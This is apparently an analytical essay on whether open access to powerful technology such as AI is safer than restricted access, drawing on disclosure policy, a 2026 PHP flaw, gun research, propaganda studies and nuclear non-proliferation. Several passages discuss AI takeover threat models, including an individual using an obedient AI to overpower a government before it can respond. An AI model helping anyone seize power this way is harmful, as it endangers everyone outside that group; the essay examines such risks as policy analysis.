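By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest probability per trial compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/*n*. For 80 years, the exact limit on the annual risk *q* is about 3.7%, found by solving (1 − *q*)^80 = 0.05. At that risk, one civilisation in twenty would get through 80 years unharmed.

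The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but it is too short to distinguish a 1% risk from zero. With an annual risk of 1%, the chance of 80 quiet years is 45%, so having had them isn't surprising. The same risk would make a catastrophe more likely than not over the next 80 years. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

We can learn a little more from near misses, but experts disagree about how to interpret them. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believed the risk was always very low.

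A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats every year, past and future, as equally risky. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had any. For individuals and small groups, *N* has been close to zero, so the record would look the same however many of them wanted to destroy civilisation. Earlier history is even less informative, since people had much weaker weapons. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. We can use past crimes to estimate roughly how many people want to kill strangers, but not how many strangers they would kill with better tools.

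### Whether easy mass destruction is possible

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement, has written several essays about individuals' power to cause destruction. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) begins by observing that a deeper understanding of nature gives ordinary people more power to do both good and harm. Anders Behring Breivik's killing of 77 people in Norway in 2011 was a tragedy but did not threaten humanity. Nielsen asks how much damage one such person could do as technology advances.

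Nielsen is most worried about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let an individual or small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects that people will eventually discover some, and sooner if they build AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He points out that even a perfectly obedient AI, of the kind Musk hoped for in 2015, could do enormous harm if its owner was someone like the leader of Aum Shinrikyo.

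The historical examples in Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) show that experts can overlook destructive possibilities. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. But both bombs took the resources of a powerful state, so the examples are much better evidence that unforeseen destructive possibilities exist than that any of them will be cheap to exploit.

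Easy mass destruction may be impossible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls a version of this view the friendly world hypothesis and says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. One argument for it is that if some simple arrangement of common materials could destroy the world, it would have arisen by chance long ago. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred naturally, and those arose at random, whereas a person who understands the relevant science can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out most fires. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, yet once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one that burned across the surface. The example is coherent, but it gives no reason to think Earth is like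 that planet.

Some historical evidence also supports the optimists. Over the past four centuries, individuals have become much more powerful, yet violence between people has declined. Nielsen takes this seriously and mentions the common explanation that empathy, cooperation and better institutions have more than offset the added danger. But he worries that institutions adapt slowly and that AI may speed up the discovery of new threats.

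He doesn't argue in detail that recipes for ruin exist, partly because a convincing argument might help somebody to find them. He admits that he is relying on intuition, and that other people's intuitions differ with their training. He suspects that many economists are unpersuaded because they have less feeling than physicists and chemists for what may be hidden in the physical world. A sceptic can reasonably give a danger nobody will describe less weight than one that somebody has demonstrated, but the lack of a description is a reason to be uncertain about the danger rather than confident that it is absent. Bostrom likewise regards his own hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

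In his most recent essay, Nielsen suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now made world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost. Vulnerability also depends on circumstances such as a population's immunity to a disease, so the same pathogen could be catastrophic in one decade and harmless in another. To judge the fourth premise for a particular technology, we would therefore need to know how much skill, money and time its worst use takes, which we can't learn from a survey of its users' morals.

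## Whether well-meaning users can contain harmful ones

The fifth premise of the argument for open access is Altman's claim that humanity's collective force can contain the bad elements. Whether this is true depends on what defenders can do with a technology, and how fast, compared with attackers.

### Offence and defence

Military scholars ask a similar question about armies. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with that of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the offence–defence balance is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage.

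In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) applied the idea to cyberattacks and other kinds of conflict. They noticed that the balance can change just because both sides invest more. For example, invaders can go around a wall that covers half of a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop them even if they have also doubled their army.

Their model of software attacks assumes a program has *N* undiscovered flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find *D* and repair them all. A fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws stays unrepaired, so the attackers can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

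| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders. The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, where a defender with enough troops can hold every part of the front.

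Missile attacks on a ship are different. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and the ship fires one at each incoming missile, then on average two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and 20 in an attack of 100. In principle the ship could fire many more interceptors, but they would start to hit one another.

The software model leaves out some things that matter in practice. Programmers keep adding flaws in new code, so defenders have to find them faster than that to reach the bottom of the table. Defenders also have to install each repair on every computer, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired computer. But if attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which makes the attackers' discoveries less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might have this effect, and considered its short-term result ambiguous.

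*D* is the number of flaws that defenders find and repair, so a billion people who use a program without reading its code add nothing to *D*. The formula does not include the number of well-meaning people.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Open access also gives attackers and defenders the same information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which side gains more. An attacker gains little from a publication if he would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made code brings less capable people into this zone.

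Publishing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it and if publication leads more people to work on a solution. There must also be an effective solution that isn't too difficult or expensive to spread. Software usually meets this condition. A programmer can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically over the internet.

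Flaws in locks are hard to defend against once they are public. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing such flaws was normal in computer security, but software can often be fixed with a download, while a building's owner has to replace the physical locks. Nuclear technology is even harder to defend against, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build better shelters.

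Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit or would want to. Automatic detection helps less than we might hope. In tests of Grover, a program that generates fake news articles, articles that got past its detector once were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. This reasoning is about deception, though, and is weaker for AI systems that now find software flaws, which can be patched.

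For the fifth premise, these factors are whether a fix exists, how quickly it spreads and whether it reaches the people exposed.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

Publicly announcing a flaw in widely used software warns users but also informs attackers. Telling only the software's maker keeps most attackers ignorant, but the maker may be slow to fix it, and a few attackers may already know. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds the flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed period. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days.

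Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analysed how long this period should be in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body chooses the period, and the maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker pays for the work but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society.

A simplified example shows why a deadline helps. Suppose a patch costs the maker $4 million divided by the number of weeks spent on it, because hurried work is expensive. Attacks cost customers $1 million a week while the flaw is secret and $16 million a week once it is public. These losses stop when the patch arrives, and the maker compensates customers for a sixteenth of what they lost.

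| When the finder publishes | Patch ready after | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the patch is ready | 8 weeks | $0.5 million | $8 million | $8.5 million |
| Immediately | 2 weeks | $2 million | $32 million | $34 million |
| After two weeks | 2 weeks | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Without a deadline, the maker has little reason to hurry and takes eight weeks to fix the flaw. If the finder publishes immediately, the maker hurries, but every attacker knows about the flaw for the two weeks the fix takes. With a two-week deadline, the maker still hurries and has fixed the flaw by the time the finder publishes it.

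In their full model, Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. They also found that the period should be shorter if some users can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the faulty feature. In a later study of real patches, Arora and other colleagues found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

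Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but a patch protects only the people who install it. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect over 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, and most copies of the worm stopped spreading. One well-meaning person had contained the attack, but only because its makers had included what amounted to an off switch. Hutchins later pleaded guilty to having written banking malware some years earlier, so the same person can be both a defender and an attacker.

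### Tools that both sides use

Security professionals also publish tools for breaking into computers, so that organisations can find their weaknesses before criminals do. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known flaws. Many people predicted a wave of break-ins that never came. But defenders didn't make much use of the opportunity either. When Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites at the end of 1996, he found serious weaknesses in over 60% of them.

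Later tools do more. Metasploit is free and contains ready-made attacks on known flaws. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Its makers vet their customers, but criminals use pirated copies. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software. Cobalt Strike accounted for 13.5% of them and Metasploit for 10.5%, though some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, searched malware and reports of attacks for traces of 129 openly published attack tools. Criminals and state hackers used many of them but mostly ignored those that took more expertise, as the idea of a Goldilocks zone predicts.

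This is good evidence that publication helps attackers. It is much harder to measure whether it helps defenders more, because nobody can count the break-ins that companies avoided by testing their own systems first. The benefit also goes mainly to organisations that can afford a security team, while a dentist's surgery or a small charity faces the same criminals without one.

Other users of Cobalt Strike could do little about the pirated copies, so any containment came from companies, courts and the police. In 2023 the software's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations in obtaining an American court order against servers running the pirated copies. The following year, police in several countries identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use and got 593 taken offline within a week. Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies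 had fallen by 80% in two years. Some criminals presumably moved to free alternatives.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 a large part of the web needed an urgent repair. PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). It had contained two serious flaws for more than a decade, and anyone could read its code. A developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, that flaw could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

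At the time, nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. The security team developed several possible repairs, but some would have broken other software and others would have created new weaknesses. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

AI-assisted research made the problem urgent. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security company that was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a way for an outsider to run any code on a vulnerable server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Such coincidences used to be uncommon. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 6% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. One case proves little, particularly when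 both groups were examining the same software, but Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of overlap would favour defenders. The case also suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found the flaw at about the same time.

PHP's developers spent the next ten weeks preparing repairs and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get them before the public did. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches were published, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online, and the project published the patches the next day. InfoQ reported that website operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had been installed.

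Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that "mass activity" began shortly after the release, whereas SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both reports can be right if many people tried and few succeeded. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract intruders, but of no real breach. None of the public attack code he could find worked. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working code and kept it private.

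Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, but also that the world was lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the October patches didn't fix everything, and many systems didn't receive them promptly. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that somebody published another flaw two days after those patches, and that PHP's developers were still preparing the fix a month later. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete. Millions of websites and servers remained unpatched at the end of October. PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices whose owners have probably never heard of it, although Sanabria thinks these are at low risk unless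 strangers can reach them over a network.

Skilled labour was the main limit on the defence. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP's core. Between July and October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through over 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person works on every patch. Companies that depend on PHP contribute little to its upkeep.

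AI may eventually remove this bottleneck. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted but repaired only 43.

PHP is close to the best case for the fifth premise, since a fix was possible and could spread over the internet. The defenders contained the danger mainly by being less open for a while. A few dozen skilled people worked in secret for ten weeks, and the researchers with working attack code didn't share it.

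### Weaknesses that take years to repair

The method that worked for PHP is much harder to apply to cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

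So a fix exists, but it will spread slowly. An organisation that wants to switch has to find every system that uses the old algorithms, and some of these are in bank cards or factory equipment that is hard to update. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have excellent engineers and brought their own switch forward, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A new algorithm also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and may later learn to decrypt. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, withholding the methods is sensible for now, because publication would help attackers at once and most defenders only after years of work.

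But the secret may not last. Two companies made such discoveries separately, though not necessarily the same ones, so others probably can too. They also now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy helps only if organisations use the time to replace the old algorithms, and most now have to do so without knowing which of their systems are in danger.

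### Guns in the hands of the majority

Defenders against firearms have no equivalent of a software patch. The attacker chooses the time and place, and an armed bystander who reacts quickly enough can protect only the people near him, not future crowds. Even so, some Americans make Altman's argument about guns. In 2012 Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association said that only "a good guy with a gun" stops a bad one.

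The FBI examined 160 attacks between 2000 and 2013 in which someone set out to kill people in a public place. Unarmed civilians restrained the attacker in 21 of them. Armed people who weren't police officers exchanged fire with him in five, and in four of those they were security guards. Over half of the attacks ended when the attacker stopped, fled or killed himself.

The economist John Lott says that the FBI misses many attacks that armed citizens stopped. For 2014 to 2021, the FBI counted 252 attacks, of which armed citizens stopped 11, or about 4%. Lott's organisation, the Crime Prevention Research Center, counted 360, of which they stopped 124, or 34%. His criticism is plausible, because an attack that someone stops early may leave nobody dead and attract little attention. But anyone searching for stories about armed citizens will find more of the attacks they stopped than of similar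 attacks that failed for other reasons. People also disagree about whether to count a quarrel that turned into a shooting. The true share probably lies between the two figures. Even by Lott's count, armed citizens stopped only about a third of the attacks.

Counting interventions leaves out the crimes that armed citizens deter and the crimes that the additional guns make possible. Research on right-to-carry laws can capture both. These laws require the authorities to let almost any adult who meets basic conditions carry a concealed handgun. In 1997 Lott and David Mustard compared American counties from 1977 to 1992 and estimated that such laws reduced murders by about 8%, rapes by 5% and serious assaults by 7%. They argued that criminals can't tell who is armed, so the laws also protect people who don't carry guns.

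Other researchers found that the estimates changed when they used different years or statistical controls. The crack cocaine epidemic also raised crime in the same period, especially in some of the states without these laws. In 2004 a committee of the American National Research Council concluded that the evidence didn't establish an effect in either direction, although one member thought it showed that the laws reduced murders.

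Later research mostly suggests that right-to-carry laws increase violence rather than reduce it. In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber compared each state that adopted such a law with a weighted combination of other states whose crime rates had previously followed a similar path. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher than this comparison predicted. RAND's 2024 review of gun research rated the evidence that these laws increase firearm homicides as "supportive", its highest grade. Some doubt remains because the laws were not randomly assigned to states, but the evidence now makes it unlikely that they reduce violence much.

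This is a problem for the fifth premise because people with permits to carry guns commit relatively few crimes. In a 2022 study of 47 large cities, Donohue and colleagues estimated that right-to-carry laws increased violent crime with guns by 29%. They attributed part of this to a rise of about 35% in gun thefts, though that estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Careful owners who mean no harm may still arm criminals if their guns are stolen, for example from their cars. The police also solved 13% fewer violent crimes.

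### When there is no time to respond

In his 2015 reply to Altman, Alexander argued that the majority might not have time to respond. He accepted that slow progress in AI would probably produce many systems of similar strength, and that Altman's approach made most sense in that case. But he worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month. Giving everyone an AI would then have little point, because soon after the first useful one appeared, events would move so fast that "nobody 'has' the AIs at all".

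Alexander also considered how a single person with an AI could overpower a government. He thought a government would probably act once it noticed someone with a quarter of its power, so the person would need an AI that could defeat the army "too quickly for the government to notice or respond to". If that were possible and the AI still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and nobody should give him their research.

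A milder version of the argument doesn't need a hard takeoff. Suppose that defenders take *L* months to design and install protection against the attacks they see today, and that attackers' capability doubles every *d* months. When the protection is in place, attackers will be 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as those it was designed for. If *L* is six months and capability doubles every two years, they will be about 19% more capable. If capability doubles every six months, they will be twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times.

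More defenders help only if they make *L* shorter. AI could greatly shorten it for software by finding flaws, writing patches and testing them within hours. It can do less where people have to replace equipment, change their habits or receive a vaccine. The longest delays may therefore remain where Shevlane and Dafoe already thought defence was hardest.

Since 2015, AI has improved more gradually than in a hard takeoff, and several companies have models of similar strength, which is closer to the world Altman described. But even a lead of a few months can matter. Two companies were the first groups known to have found the cryptographic weaknesses, and they reported them to a government. If a criminal group had found them first, the majority might have learned of them only once thefts of money or secrets began.

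## Whether restricted access puts technology in better hands

The sixth premise of the argument for open access is that restricted access would do no better. This is a comparison, so it can't be judged by the general public's faults alone. When most people can't have a technology, someone else usually has it, such as a government, a large company or a selected group of experts. In December 2026, for example, two AI companies and a few government agencies knew of weaknesses in the internet's cryptography that nobody else could examine.

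Governments tend to have a powerful technology whether or not access is restricted. Opening access usually just adds other holders, who may restrain the government, attack somebody or do neither.

### Deaths caused by states and by terrorists

States have killed far more people than terrorists have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in combat. He later raised his estimate to 262 million for the whole century, mainly by adding the famine under Mao Zedong and more deaths under colonial rule. The Global Terrorism Database lists a little over 400,000 deaths, including attackers, in attacks by non-state groups from 1970 to 2017.

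Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He combined other people's estimates, many made before the Soviet archives opened, and attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder later estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. But even without Rummel's totals, states have killed far more people than terrorists have. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly 15 times the terrorism database's total for nearly half a century.

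In most years, though, rebels may kill more civilians than governments do. In *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War*, Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman (2007) compiled figures on the deliberate killing of civilians in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2004. Rebels were generally more violent. Governments killed relatively few civilians except in a few years with mass killings, above all 1994, when the Rwandan genocide took place. State violence is therefore another harm that is hard to judge from an average year.

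The totals also reflect the means people had. Hitler and Stalin had armies, railways and secret police, while most terrorist groups have had a few dozen members with guns and bombs. Aum Shinrikyo would have killed many more people if its weapons had worked. The totals also leave out the murders that states prevent through policing, which nobody can count. Rummel found that totalitarian regimes did most of the killing, so his figures are a strong argument against giving a technology only to a dictator but a weak one against letting an elected government license it.

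Mass killings by states count against restriction only if wider access would have prevented some of them. In Rwanda, many of the killers used machetes and clubs. Anyone could get these weapons, including the Tutsi, but the Tutsi were a minority facing the army, the militias and many of their neighbours.

### Radio under political control

Access to broadcasting was much more restricted than access to machetes, because transmitters were expensive and governments decided who could use the airwaves. Economists have measured how much it mattered who controlled broadcasting.

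Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas of Germany with better and worse access to radio. They used differences in access that came from geography rather than local politics, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. The democratic Weimar government controlled the radio and introduced political news that favoured itself. Between 1930 and early 1933, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen.

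Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis took over the radio. By the election five weeks later, their broadcasts had cancelled all of the earlier effect. The Nazi vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44%, though radio can explain only part of this, since the Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents. In the following years, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. But Adena and colleagues also found that the propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and backfired where it had been weak, reducing support for anti-Semitic policies.

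These results count both for and against restriction. While a democratic government controlled the transmitters, its broadcasts seem to have slowed the Nazis down. But central control also let the Nazis take over the whole medium within weeks of gaining one office. We can't tell from the comparison what would have happened if every party had owned a station. The Nazis might have gained an audience sooner.

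In Rwanda, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi before and during the genocide. It was nominally private, but its founders were Hutu extremists close to the president. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages that could receive the station with those that could not. Hills blocked the signal to some villages, so reception varied for reasons that had little to do with ethnic hatred. He measured violence by how many people the authorities later prosecuted for it.

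*Don't believe in propaganda?* (Blattman, 2010) summarises an early version of the research, in which full radio coverage raised violence by civilians by 65% and organised violence by 77%, compared with no coverage. In the published estimate, the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence. Both results can be right if most villages had poor reception. For example, if a sixth of otherwise similar villages had full coverage and the rest had none, a 65% increase would account for about a tenth of the total. Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the broadcasts drew in militia members from neighbouring villages, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

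Scott Straus, a political scientist who had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out, the estimate can't refute this. It measures the radio's effect during a war, when officials were telling people to kill, so we can't infer what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Coverage is also only a rough guide to listening, because people in a village within range may have had few radios or preferred another station. Judging this takes detailed knowledge of Rwandans' habits. So the 10% figure is quite uncertain, and even if it is right, about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station.

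In both countries, the people who controlled the broadcasts were much worse people than the average listener. They had gained control through political appointment or connections, which don't select for decency.

### Whether power makes people selfish

A further problem is that decent people may become worse once they are in charge, as Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt suggests. History is a poor test of this because corrupt people may be keener to seek power. Experimenters can avoid this bias by choosing at random who gets power.

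In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues appointed 162 students at a Swiss business school as leaders in a version of the dictator game. By default, a leader received 220 points, worth real money, and each follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to benefit the followers, or take 50 more, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 more points and took 180 from their followers. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the experiment at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders.

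| Leader's power | Selfish choices, Swiss experiment | Selfish choices, repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made selfish choices more common in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in Switzerland. Even the effect of the fourth option is somewhat fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

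The results may also reflect temptation more than corruption. The fourth option offered leaders three times as much extra money as the third. The total loss was the same however many followers a leader had, so a leader with three followers took 20 points from each rather than 60 from one person, which may have felt less harmful. Technology can also spread harm thinly, as when a fraudster takes a dollar from each of a million people.

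In a longer experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. They then appointed 168 leaders and gave some of them more power in the later rounds. Among leaders who had not endorsed that option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the later rounds, compared with 19% of those with more. Leaders who had scored high on an honesty questionnaire were less selfish at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected the others.

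DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reported more hopeful findings than the Swiss result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment, taking into account people's moral identity, or how important being moral is to their sense of who they are. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity behaved more selfishly, while people with a strong one behaved less selfishly. DeCelles and colleagues attributed this to moral awareness, which power seemed to increase in people with a strong moral identity and reduce in the others. The Swiss result doesn't directly contradict this, since honesty is a different trait and the Swiss leaders had actual power over money, but it is a reason to doubt that good character is enough protection.

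Larger reviews suggest that power has no single moral effect. Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to take risks and behave aggressively. Sabey says that power, like caffeine, strengthens tendencies people already have. In 2024, Lamprinakos and four colleagues found that power could increase or reduce cheating, depending on which of their own thoughts it made people trust.

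Zhu, He and Sun (2024) reviewed 48 Chinese and English papers on experiments that temporarily made people feel powerful or powerless. On average, this had no significant effect on how much people helped, gave or cooperated. But when others could see what they did, people who felt powerful were considerably more generous, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, they seemed less generous, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pattern is tentative because only 23 of the review's 106 results came from experiments that clearly made behaviour either visible or private. However, *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that, among 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more even when anonymous.

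Experiments in which students divide small sums are weak evidence about how ministers and chief executives behave. But if power mostly strengthens the character people already have, restricting a technology works well only if someone selects its holders for their character, and elections, promotions and business success are poor ways to do that. Restricted access also tends to give the holders power over people without access, which is the kind of power these experiments study. Open access creates less of this power, unless the technology lets any user attack people who can't defend themselves.

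### Arguments against trusting elites

Goertzel and Pitt distrust closed groups even if their members are "genuine saints". Outsiders can seize control by force, somebody can subvert the leadership, and a member can defect for money, for power or over a quarrel. Nuclear secrets have leaked in similar ways. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed information to the Soviet Union because he was a communist. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later supplied uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Goertzel and Pitt also think that closed projects receive less criticism, so their mistakes last longer. But they accept that malevolent people could adapt an open project, and conclude that neither approach solves every problem.

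In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard, who developed free software for scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, regards the people who build superhuman AI as agents of all humanity, much as politicians are agents of voters. They could serve themselves at humanity's expense, and he expects the temptation to be intense because so much is at stake. Transparency is the usual safeguard, so he concludes that they should publish their designs.

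This argument supports publishing decisions more than it supports publishing a working system. Shareholders can read a bank's accounts without knowing the combination to its safe. Inspectors could examine an AI system in confidence, although the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

Hibbard realised that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs. Like Altman, he expected good AIs to stop the bad ones, and he thought progress would be gradual enough for democratic governments to respond. He also noted that the people who used his own software had been surprisingly generous and helpful. He admitted that this was anecdotal, and people who join a scientific software project are hardly typical of those who would want a very powerful AI.

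### What nuclear weapons show

Nuclear weapons are the best example of successful restriction. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. American promises of protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own.

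Restricting access to nuclear weapons didn't put them in especially good hands. Stalin and Mao were among the first leaders to have them. The United States, a democracy, is the only country to have used them in war, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Restriction helped mainly by keeping the number of holders small. Suppose 100 million people could each launch a nuclear attack. For nine leaders to produce the same expected number of attacks, each would have to be about 11 million times as likely to attack as the average person in that group. A weapon that can devastate civilisation in a single use may therefore be much safer with a few bad holders than with a great many good ones.

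Nuclear weapons were also unusually easy to restrict. The materials for a bomb come only from large and expensive plants, and other countries can detect a test from far away. Goertzel and Pitt think a secret project to build general AI would be much harder to discover. They warn that a ban that many countries broke could be worse than no ban, because the work would move to countries that cared less about ethics.

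Hibbard thinks the comparison with AI is poor for another reason. Leaders have little to gain from using nuclear weapons, which would destroy wealth and their own legitimacy. A small group that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity, and could use AI to stop anyone else from developing it. If he is right, leaders' restraint with nuclear weapons since 1945 is weak evidence that they would show restraint with a technology that could make them richer and harder to remove.

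### How openness narrows the leader's advantage

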